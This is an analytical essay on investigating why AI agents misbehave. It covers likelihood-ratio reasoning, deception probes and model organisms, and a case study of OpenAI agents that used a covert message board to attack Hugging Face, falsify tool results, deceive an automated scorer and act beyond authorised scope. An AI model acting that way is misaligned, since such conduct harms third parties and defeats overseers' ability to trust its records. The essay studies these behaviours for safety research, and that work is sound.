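Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes these marks. If every training example concerns baking, a model can predict the examples slightly better if its activations always represent baking. When they removed the average difference from the activations, the organisms predicted their training text less well. In two of the three models tested, they also predicted unrelated text better, as expected from overfitting. Mixing unrelated text into the training greatly weakened the marks, and when the training contained equal amounts of both kinds of text, the investigator could no longer reliably identify the subject. In one model, this also weakened the false belief that the researchers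 wanted to implant. Broad training of the kind used to turn a model into a chat assistant left few marks or none. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found that a single main direction of change in the weights could likewise isolate an implanted behaviour.

This is a strong objection to claims that a method will work on real models because it worked on model organisms. A tendency to cheat that a model picked up across thousands of different training tasks would probably be more spread out. The objection applies most to methods that compare a model with its earlier version, and the AuditBench tools did not make that comparison. Failures on model organisms still count against a tool, because if it can't find a flaw that leaves unusually visible marks, there is little reason to expect it to find a less visible one.

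### Telling apart two models that act alike

A better test of forensics would keep the behaviour the same and vary the reason for it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes making two models that take the same bad action, one knowingly and the other by mistake. The investigator writes a report on each model, and a separate language model judges the reports. The investigator passes only if the reports incriminate the misaligned model and clear the other, so anyone who always blames confusion or always blames misalignment would fail.

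The post describes a rough version based on a payment task. One agent has an ordinary instruction to repay a friend and a secret one to send money to an account whose name differs from the friend's by one letter. To make the innocent counterpart, the researchers have an agent do only the ordinary task, then change the friend's name to the wrong spelling throughout its transcript. Both transcripts then contain the same payment.

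This is a useful start, but neither agent quite suits the test. The innocent agent made no mistake because, according to its edited record, it paid the right person. The guilty agent was following a prompt, so the investigator would have to work without seeing the prompt or the agent's reasoning. In a more convincing version, the difference between the agents would come from training, and the innocent one would be wrong about something it could have checked.

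There is some evidence that investigators can distinguish models that appear to behave alike. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. For example, one failed to warn users about clear dangers, and another argued against its own shutdown. Each had a counterpart without the hidden behaviour. Ten standard attempts to elicit the behaviour produced it at about the same rate in both.

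The researchers then trained each pair on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour, but allowed only 5% of the model's parameters to change. In every pair, the model with the hidden behaviour learned to show it openly sooner. If too few parameters could change, neither model learned, and if all of them could, both learned and the difference disappeared. The measure for larger models is:

recovered elicitability = behaviour score after limited training / behaviour score after full training

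For Qwen3.6-35B, an ordinary model that sometimes falsely claims to have run code, this figure was 0.64 for those claims when 5% of the parameters being trained could change. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that an earlier large search had never got the model to produce.

The method detects a tendency but does not identify the motive behind it. Two models that delete monitors for different reasons might both learn to delete them quickly. An investigator could train them on something that only the misaligned model should be inclined to do, such as lying about the deletion, but nobody has shown that this works. Kane and colleagues also did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit. Before testing it on AuditBench models, they kept only the seven that showed their supposed hidden behaviour clearly enough, so even a "known" flaw needs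 checking.

### Combining several findings

When no single finding is decisive, an investigator can combine them using likelihood ratios (LRs). As in the earlier calculation for a broken monitor, a finding's ratio is its probability if the model is misaligned divided by its probability if the model is innocent. A ratio of 1 should change nothing. If the findings are independent, meaning that among misaligned models, and among innocent ones, one finding makes the others no more or less likely, their ratios multiply:

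odds after = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃

Suppose an agent has deleted a monitoring script, and an investigator initially thinks there is a 5% chance (odds of 1 to 19) that this was misalignment. The agent then leaves the deletion out of its report, which has a likelihood ratio of 4. A deception probe fires, with a ratio of 3, and an activation verbalizer's output mentions avoiding oversight, with a ratio of 5. The inputs in these examples are illustrative, because nobody has measured such ratios for real incidents.

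(1/19) × 4 × 3 × 5 = 60/19 ≈ 3.16

Odds of 3.16 to 1 are a probability of about 76%. But the probe and the verbalizer read the same activations, and either might react simply because the agent has been reading about monitoring. This is a shared confound, so the investigator can't multiply 3 by 5. The right number is the ratio for getting both results together. If 60% of misaligned models would produce both, and 12% of innocent ones, the pair is worth only 5:

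(1/19) × 4 × 5 = 20/19 ≈ 1.05

The probability is now about 51%. In this example, the probe adds no evidence once the verbalizer's description is known. A finding that the same confound couldn't produce would be more useful, for example that the agent deletes the script less often when it has nothing to gain. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends collecting such independent evidence when no single piece of evidence is conclusive.

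The ratios also depend on how the investigator obtained the findings. Suppose a test catches 30% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 2% of innocent ones, so a positive result has a ratio of 15. An investigator who runs 20 such independent tests and reports only that one was positive has much weaker evidence. At least one test would be positive for nearly every misaligned model, but also for 33% of innocent ones, so the ratio is about 3. Investigators should therefore report every test they ran.

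A benign explanation that nobody has considered can mislead investigators just as much. The 2% rate may be right for models that are merely confused, but a model that thinks it is supposed to play along with a test might set off the same alarm 60% of the time. If one in ten innocent models thinks this, the overall false alarm rate is 7.8%, and the ratio falls from 15 to less than 4. Investigators could easily have missed DeepSeek R1's wish to be consistent with its earlier self, so they should be cautious about very large ratios.

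Even measured rates can depend heavily on the method used. *Position* by Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (not the self-consistency paper with the same short title) argues that research on human-like misalignment needs stronger evidence. They rescored the same answers with different judge models and cut-offs, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also tested two published deception probes on honest text, and the probes often fired on sarcasm, on an actor rehearsing deceptive lines, and on translations of such lines. An investigator who had measured false alarms only on plain factual answers would have trusted these probes far too much.

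### What a negative result is worth

Finding nothing also has a likelihood ratio. If a concealment test catches 30% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 2% of innocent ones, a negative result occurs for 70% of misaligned models and 98% of innocent ones:

LR = 0.70 / 0.98 ≈ 0.71

If the probability of misalignment starts at 5%, this negative result lowers it only to about 3.6%. If other evidence had already raised it to 51%, it would fall to about 43%. A positive result on the same test would raise 5% to 44%. So a positive result can be strong evidence of misalignment even when a negative result does very little to clear the model. Kimi K2 Thinking's review-scope test may well be like this, but nobody knows how many misaligned models it would have caught.

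To clear a model, an investigator needs a test that rarely misses misalignment. If the test caught 95% of misaligned models, a negative result would lower a 5% probability of misalignment to about 0.3%. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly argues that a clean result on tests developers run before releasing a model is reassuring only if the tests reliably detect misalignment. For that, the model must be unable to evade the tests, and training must not have hidden the misbehaviour without removing it.

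Before using a concealment test on a suspect model, investigators can try it on a model organism, which here means a similar model that researchers have trained to conceal things. The suspect's clean result should carry little weight if the test also clears the model organism, and more weight if the test catches it. Even then, a model that learned to conceal things without anyone training it to might be harder to catch.

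Repeating a negative test doesn't necessarily help either, because a model that passed because it recognised the test may pass a hundred times for the same reason. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, studies this as a problem of identifiability, which is whether the available data could ever distinguish between two possibilities. If a model can detect signs that it is being evaluated and change its behaviour accordingly, good behaviour in a finite set of tests is consistent with more than one underlying disposition. More tests of the same kind don't solve this, but tests that the model can't distinguish from real work would help.

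### Which evidence supports which claim

Gupta and colleagues propose matching evidence to the type of claim, which may be that a behaviour occurs, that it has harmful effects, or that it has a particular cause. Researchers often describe a behaviour with a word such as "deception" that readers take as a claim about its cause. The table applies the same idea to an incident in which an agent deleted a monitoring script. The combinations of evidence in the table are minimums and would not settle every case.

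| Claim | Least combination of evidence | Usual way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| What happened: the agent deleted the script | A complete transcript that the agent could not edit, and a snapshot of the files | The record is incomplete, or the agent changed it |
| What caused it: a comment calling the script temporary logging made deletion more likely | Enough reruns with and without the comment, and a placebo edit | The edit changes something else, or another factor hides the effect |
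| What the model represented: it registered the script as a monitor | A probe, feature or description that holds up on new data, and a comparison with innocent runs that involve similar files | The tool detects the subject of the text, or the verbalizer invents a detail |
| What the model knew: it recognised that the engineer would object | Two signs of knowledge with different confounds, such as deleting the script after reading a clear prohibition and hiding the deletion when given the chance | The model can recognise the problem when asked but did not do so when it acted |
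| What the model is disposed to do: it will disable oversight in other jobs | Correct predictions in several unrelated tasks, including realistic ones, with a comparison model | All the tasks share a cue, or the model behaves differently when it notices a test |

An investigator doesn't have to establish these claims in order. Reruns can show that a comment caused the deletion without access to activations. A developer can learn that an agent disables oversight in many jobs before knowing whether it realises that engineers object. That is enough reason to restrict the agent.

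People often use evidence for one claim to support a different one. For example, the features for evasion in Claude Mythos Preview's permissions case support a claim about what the model represented, but not the claim that it expected the user to object.

### Whether internal evidence can persuade anyone

Even a correct conclusion has little effect if decision-makers don't believe it. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals alone will rarely convince them to do anything expensive. Suppose a well-tested tool indicates that an action would have terrible consequences that are unlikely to be accidental, but people can't see what is wrong with the action even after an explanation. The essay argues that a company probably wouldn't withdraw a valuable model on that basis, or because a deception probe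 fired suspiciously often. To prompt a strong response, the evidence would have to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

Internal evidence does have other uses, according to the essay. It can help investigators find an input that makes the model do something obviously bad, support one interpretation of a bad act over another, and change the plans of staff who do find it convincing. But the essay warns against searching too hard for a damning input, since enough effort might make any model look misaligned. A reader who didn't know about the failed attempts would overestimate the evidence, as with the 20 tests that produced a single positive.

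Some people who work on model internals have replied that findings can be useful without persuading everyone, and that someone who wants accurate beliefs should take account of a reliable probe even if a board of directors would not. Others see the essay as a challenge to explain their results better, and expect the two kinds of evidence to converge because researchers will be able to check their tools against misbehaviour that everyone can see.

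The essay is probably right about what would persuade people now. Verbalizers invent details and probes fire on sarcasm, so an executive can reasonably refuse to withdraw a model when the evidence for doing so comes from one of these tools. This could change if a tool built up a record of correctly predicting behaviour. The essay allows something similar, that malign-looking internal reasoning could be convincing if it also predicts what the model does.

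The disagreement is narrower in forensics because an investigation starts with a bad act that everyone can see, and only the reason for it is in dispute. Reruns, as well as the original act, provide behavioural evidence about that reason. If an agent deletes the script only when deletion would let it avoid being watched, a decision-maker can understand that without knowing what an activation is. Internal evidence would matter most when every feasible rerun gives the same result whether or not the model had a bad motive, but there would then also be the least behavioural evidence to support it.

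Behaviour doesn't always convince people either. Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the think tank CSIS, describes staged tests in which models weakened oversight, resisted correction and used coercion. Musheno considers these results a reason for urgent work, but not evidence that released models are malicious. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* predicts that such scepticism will make real cases of misalignment hard to prove. Many alarming incidents have had innocent explanations, and sensational reports about AI have made people less willing to believe the next one.

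Developers have many options short of withdrawing a misaligned model, as *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out in response to the common objection that they would keep using it whatever the evidence. They could accept a less useful model in return for closer monitoring, or give the safety team more staff and computing power. A company racing its competitors has its own reason to act, because a model that sabotages research slows the company down. Some people doubt the risk only because they find the theoretical arguments unconvincing, so a concrete case might change their minds.

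Gupta and colleagues argue that acting on a finding requires different evidence from calling it established. A well-documented behaviour can justify monitoring, further investigation and incident reports even if its cause is unknown. Restricting a model's use requires evidence that the behaviour does real harm. Investigators should support these measures where the risk warrants them, without claiming to know the motive.

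A developer could also decide in advance how to respond to a given result. The Redwood essay suggests that internal evidence might trigger commitments a company had already made, perhaps even a legally binding contract between people who disagree about the risk. For instance, a company might agree to suspend an agent's access to monitoring code if a probe with a measured false alarm rate repeatedly flagged the agent. The parties would then have to argue about the probe's error rates before they knew which model it would flag.

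## The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and outside investigators had to infer why almost entirely from what the agents had written and done. OpenAI had been testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified security flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which should have had no contact with each other or with the internet, but some found a way to leave each other messages. Between July 8 and 13, about 1,200 agents used this unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

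In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, examine why the agents carried out the attack. They found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked, not to steal answers, and that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope.

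### How the investigators worked

OpenAI hosted the investigators for six days in total, two at the end of July and the rest over two visits in August. The two sides agreed on seven questions to investigate, covering the models and their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether ExploitGym had contributed. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, but their main evidence was an archive of over 70,000 messages and files from the board, and transcripts that included the raw chains of thought.

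The way OpenAI selected the transcripts affected how much of the attack the investigators could see. They first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied the transcripts of all 1,196 ExploitGym runs from July 7 to July 13 that mentioned the board. Together, the two sets contained about 1,300 transcripts.

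On the third visit the investigators traced another 100 messages. For 93 of them, an AI analyst found the exact step at which an agent wrote the message. For six more it found the likely author but not the step, mostly because that part of the transcript was missing, and for one it found neither. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. Wilson's method gives an interval of about 95% to 99.8% for the first figure and 86% to 97% for the second, so both conclusions are reasonable. The test can't detect an agent that joined the attack without writing on the board.

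Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at one million each, one person would need more than 30 working years to read 1,300 transcripts, so the investigators used instances of GPT-5.6 Sol as analysts. They spent about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided.

The analysts made 12 sweeps, each looking for one behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. In each sweep, an analyst went through every transcript in sections, listed the passages that showed the behaviour and rated each one's importance from 1 to 5. Another analyst then read the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the others, and wrote up its conclusions. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, only some of which the investigators could check themselves.

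### What the agents wanted

The order of events is the best evidence about motive. Within an hour of the first message on the main board, late on July 8, an agent suggested a way to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes METR and Redwood as saying that the agents verified this method within hours of finding each other. They did not get into Hugging Face's systems until July 11, so they had their answers more than a day before the attack.

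The agents kept going because they had wrongly concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag by the wrong route. OpenAI ran no such check, and the flags they already had would have earned full marks. Between the evening of July 9 and the start of the attack, most activity on the board was aimed at making an improperly obtained flag look legitimate. This work led to the attack, because the agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show how the scoring worked.

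The agents' stated reasons provide weaker support. An AI analyst read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and noted every reason it could find.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or transcripts of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
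| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all the agents had both of the top two reasons, so these counts hardly distinguish them. When the analyst had to choose a primary motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. These motives can be hard to separate, because an agent might want a transcript of another run either for the solution it contained or to see how the scorer had judged one. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these classifications carefully. Many agents had no clear plan and joined hoping to find something useful.

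The behaviour of one leading agent fits the explanation about the scorer. It had already seen its own flag and was coordinating hundreds of other agents as they searched for a way to make flags look legitimate. It sent some of them to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the ExploitGym programs. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. However, its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

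Investigators could have separated the two motives more clearly with an experiment that gave new agents, at the start, the scorer's source code, including a check for how they obtained the flag. This would have removed most of the reason to attack Hugging Face to understand the scorer, without changing the reason to attack it for solutions.

Wijk and colleagues also describe a general inclination to help other agents. This appears as a reason for joining the attack in only 21 of the 100 transcripts, but what agents did for each other before the attack is better evidence. Some ran experiments for the group that could ruin their own task, and some used the end of their run to pass on what they had learned.

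Volunteering was less selfless than it looks, because many of the volunteers had seen their flag improperly and expected to fail whatever they did. One agent still had a very large budget when it agreed, under pressure from others, to end its run. It reasoned that its "own utility" was perhaps "already near zero". Another agent, which had invented one of these experiments, cancelled its own attempt when it decided the risk to its task was too high. An investigator who wanted to find out how much the agents would give up for each other would have to study the ones that still expected to pass.

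### Whether they knew it was out of scope

OpenAI instructed the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned them that they would fail if they used any other approach. The agents discussed this restriction at length. One noted that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

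To check how common this was, AI analysts searched a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts. They often found agents acknowledging that their own or others' actions were unintended, and found none that had concluded the attack was part of the task. But finding none in 30 transcripts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, and finding none in 10 is compatible with a rate of up to about 26%, so dozens of the 700 agents could have thought the attack was allowed.

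Some agents' refusals are further evidence that they understood. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, citing what the investigators paraphrased as "huge ethical risks". A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, but dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get access). The agent that vetoed it had apparently found the Hugging Face credentials used in the attack.

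These moral concerns rarely changed the outcome. Of the 533 agents already active on the board in the hours before the attack, over 90% joined. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. Some reasoned that alerting someone wasn't their task or that they had no user to tell, but they did not look for a way to report the attack. Investigators could rerun the task with an obvious reporting channel to test how much the lack of one mattered.

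By the definition used in model forensics, this is fairly strong evidence of misalignment. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation, an excuse that complicated its case. That excuse does not appear in the excerpts that Wijk and colleagues quote here, and one agent described what it had found as evidence of a "massive real HF security breach".

The messages from other agents are harder to interpret. Some agents may have taken an assignment from the board as an instruction, and a few treated the board as an authority that could give permission. Such an agent could know that the user had not authorised the attack and still be confused about whose approval it needed. To test whether the messages influenced the agents, investigators could have restarted them just before they joined and removed the assignments from what they read.

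### Hiding from the scorer and from people

At least 20% of the agents clearly wanted to tamper with the record of their own actions. Earlier estimates of around 50% used looser criteria that also counted some other tampering with the scorer. Whenever the investigators saw an agent give a reason, it wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not a person. This fits the explanation that the agents were mainly concerned with the scorer. It also shows that they expected an honest record to disqualify them.

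The sweeps found very little reasoning about hiding from people, and most of the clearest examples involved Hugging Face or other targets of the attack. For example, agents sometimes attached harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious changes. Agents reasoned much more often about getting past automated security checks, usually because a check was blocking their next step.

OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. But a falsified record misleads everyone who reads it, whether or not the agent had them in mind. An agent that learns to fool automated scorers could also use what it learned against its developers.

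A search found no attempts by the agents to alter their chains of thought, although a scorer that read everything would have found their plans there. The investigators don't know why, but suggest that the agents may have learned in training that scorers ignore reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. This makes the chains of thought better evidence, because the agents wrote freely about cheating and deception, apparently without expecting anyone to hold it against them.

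### Transcripts the agents had altered

The tool results in the transcripts are less reliable. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%) contain results that the agents falsified. The falsified results that investigators found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". Investigators could also see in an agent's transcript the steps it took to prepare such a test.

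The true number is probably higher, because the sweep missed some known cases, including one by the agent that had started the board. Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler falsification and found none. They argue that agents able to erase all signs of tampering would probably have left some intermediate attempts behind. The argument is sensible but depends on the same AI analysts noticing those attempts.

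Wijk and colleagues found falsified results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Perhaps the graders and monitors use logs other than these transcripts, or perhaps OpenAI meant only that the agents failed to erase earlier entries. A developer that relies on its logs in an investigation needs to know which explanation is correct.

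Many agents also tried to change their past records, particularly to hide that they had already seen their flag. The investigators found no attempt that succeeded up to July 13. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had broken into more of its own systems, so ruling out changes to the archive would require checking the days in between. Most transcripts are also missing a little activity, partly because the software sometimes reset an agent's working environment and deleted its recent history.

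The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent read a clock. When they tested this method by hiding a known time and estimating it from the known times around it, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Even a nine-hour error would not change the conclusion that the agents had their flags before they attacked Hugging Face. But it could affect the order of events that were closer together, such as whether an agent read an assignment before or after it decided to join.

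Falsified tool results are most dangerous to an investigation of motive when a claim depends on what the model saw before it acted. An investigator can check each important result against the agent's reaction in its chain of thought, other agents' messages from the same time, and records from the company it attacked. Hugging Face had its own logs of the intrusion, which an agent in OpenAI's systems could not have changed by editing its own transcript.

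### Analysts from the same model family

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and the same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. Sol's summary never made clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst reviewed the case and suggested that the summary might have made the behaviour sound too concerning.

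The analysts made ordinary mistakes as well. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch any analyst lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if one had.

These problems don't weaken all the findings equally. An analyst that sympathises with the agents is more likely to miss deception than to invent it, so the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is the least secure. Indeed, an early sweep for deception missed the falsified tool results. The finding that agents knew they were out of scope is more secure, because it goes against the analysts' apparent bias and people can read the quoted reasoning themselves.

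Investigators could reduce the risk by giving the same transcripts to a model from another company and comparing the results. They could also measure how much the analysts miss by having people label a random sample of passages, or by planting known examples of deception. Wijk and colleagues do not report a miss rate, and without one readers cannot tell how much a sweep that finds almost nothing should reassure them.

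### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, August 26. The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI classes the attack as reward hacking and says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". That fits the 89 agents in the sample that were looking for solutions or transcripts, but it doesn't explain why agents that could already produce any flag attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's report also covers a longer period, including May, when agents did search Hugging Face for a missing file. That may have influenced how the company described the July attack.

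Most of OpenAI's explanation concerns where the behaviour came from, which the outside investigators had agreed not to examine. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to impossible tasks, persistence and a learned habit of cooperation.

No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks in OpenAI's tests. These made up 22% of the tasks, but 93% of those discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

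(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI concludes that being unable to solve a task was a major reason for agents to look for other ways to succeed. Some of the association may be due to time, because an agent that can't solve its task has longer to come across the board than one that can stop after solving it.

Participation also rose with the reasoning budget that OpenAI gave an agent. If OpenAI assigned these budgets at random, this comparison would be close to an experiment on the effect of budget. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and suggests that persistence amplified its misconduct. But a larger budget gives any agent more opportunity to participate, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect came from persistence training.

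To study how the agents learned to cooperate, OpenAI reviewed chains of thought from earlier training. It normally trains its models to work together through an official tool. In rare cases, agents had left notes in shared systems, and other agents had found them and replied, even when the tool was switched off. In one of the training runs that produced the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit spread from training with the official tool.

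The review also found examples of training that had rewarded similar misconduct. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it. The agent got access to the original, copied it and earned a reward. Such cases became more common during the training runs that led to the incident.

This history fits what the outside investigators saw on the board, but a more capable model might have discovered cooperation even without that training. To test OpenAI's explanation, researchers would have to train a similar model without the multi-agent tool, or without the rewarded misconduct, and see whether the behaviour became rarer.

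### Experiments and reading

OpenAI ran one experiment that bears on causes. After the incident, it built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its ExploitGym task, then ran it with the system prompt and surrounding software from one of its products. In preliminary results, the rate of misconduct with this setup could be less than 1% of the rate with the simpler prompts used in research.

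The large drop has several possible causes. The product's system prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds, and the surrounding software may also change what the model can do or how it understands its job. OpenAI attributes this software to ChatGPT in one passage and to Codex, its coding product, in another. It does not name the model it tested, and it had stopped all use of the main model by July 25. If the prompt caused the drop, the result suggests that models in this situation can respect limits when reminded, which would fit agents that recognised the rule but gave it too little weight. OpenAI could check whether the prompt was responsible by changing the prompt and the software separately.

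The table shows what kind of evidence supports each of the main causal claims, and the claim about knowledge.

| Claim | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer (Wijk and colleagues) | The order of events, and the reasons given by 100 agents | Reading |
| They knew the attack was out of scope (Wijk and colleagues) | Remarks in a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, and a few refusals | Reading |
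| Impossible tasks encouraged the misconduct (OpenAI) | Unsolved tasks dominated the board | Correlation |
| Longer runs increased it (OpenAI) | Participation at different reasoning budgets | Comparison, possibly close to an experiment |
| Training taught improvised cooperation (OpenAI) | Chains of thought from training, and changes in severity over time | Reading and correlation |
| Product prompts and software reduce the misconduct (OpenAI) | The evaluation built after the incident | Experiment |

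Neither team reports any measurement of activations. The outside investigators did not rerun the main model either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and would not let even its own researchers use it. OpenAI had good reason to contain a model that had just attacked another company, but the decision stopped investigators from testing their explanations on that model. A developer could let investigators run experiments on such a model in an environment with simulated tools and no connection to real systems.

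The investigators could have run some experiments without the main model. They had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including with its cybersecurity filters off, but used it only as an analyst. They could have given Sol a solvable and an impossible version of the same task, or shown it the board with and without messages from other agents. These experiments would have been a partial substitute, because Sol might have behaved differently from the main model. The investigators had six days and a very large set of transcripts, so it is understandable that they read the transcripts first.

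### The terms of access

OpenAI set the period and had to agree to the questions. The terms excluded three questions that METR's general proposal for such investigations includes: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. As a result, Wijk and colleagues could say a good deal about why the agents joined this attack but much less about how the models tend to behave elsewhere.

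OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public. It limited the report to 30 direct excerpts from the chains of thought, and the investigators paraphrased the rest. Readers can't check the paraphrased passages for wording that suggests doubt or sarcasm, which matters when the evidence comes from reading what the model wrote. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they note in the text.

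They also acknowledge that, while drafting the report and negotiating the redactions, they knew a harsh account might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their substantive conclusions. METR took no payment apart from the free credits.

Critics say that the team was far too small, and that an assessment can't be independent if the company under investigation chooses the scope and can refuse access next time. Others point out that OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them much better data after they identified gaps. Both points are fair. The extra visits greatly improved the account of what happened on the board, but the excluded questions stayed out of scope and the investigators still had no access to the main model.

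Forlini also notes that OpenAI's report omits the prompt it gave the agents. The outside investigators describe the prompt's main restrictions, but the exact wording could have affected how clearly the agents understood them. Publishing the prompt would also let other researchers try the same instructions on models they can run.

The dates left out some of the most relevant behaviour. On July 19, according to OpenAI, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of part of OpenAI's own systems. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was therefore not the only one that would exploit such access. It is less clear whether the later agents would have started anything similar on their own, since they relied on what the earlier agents had left.
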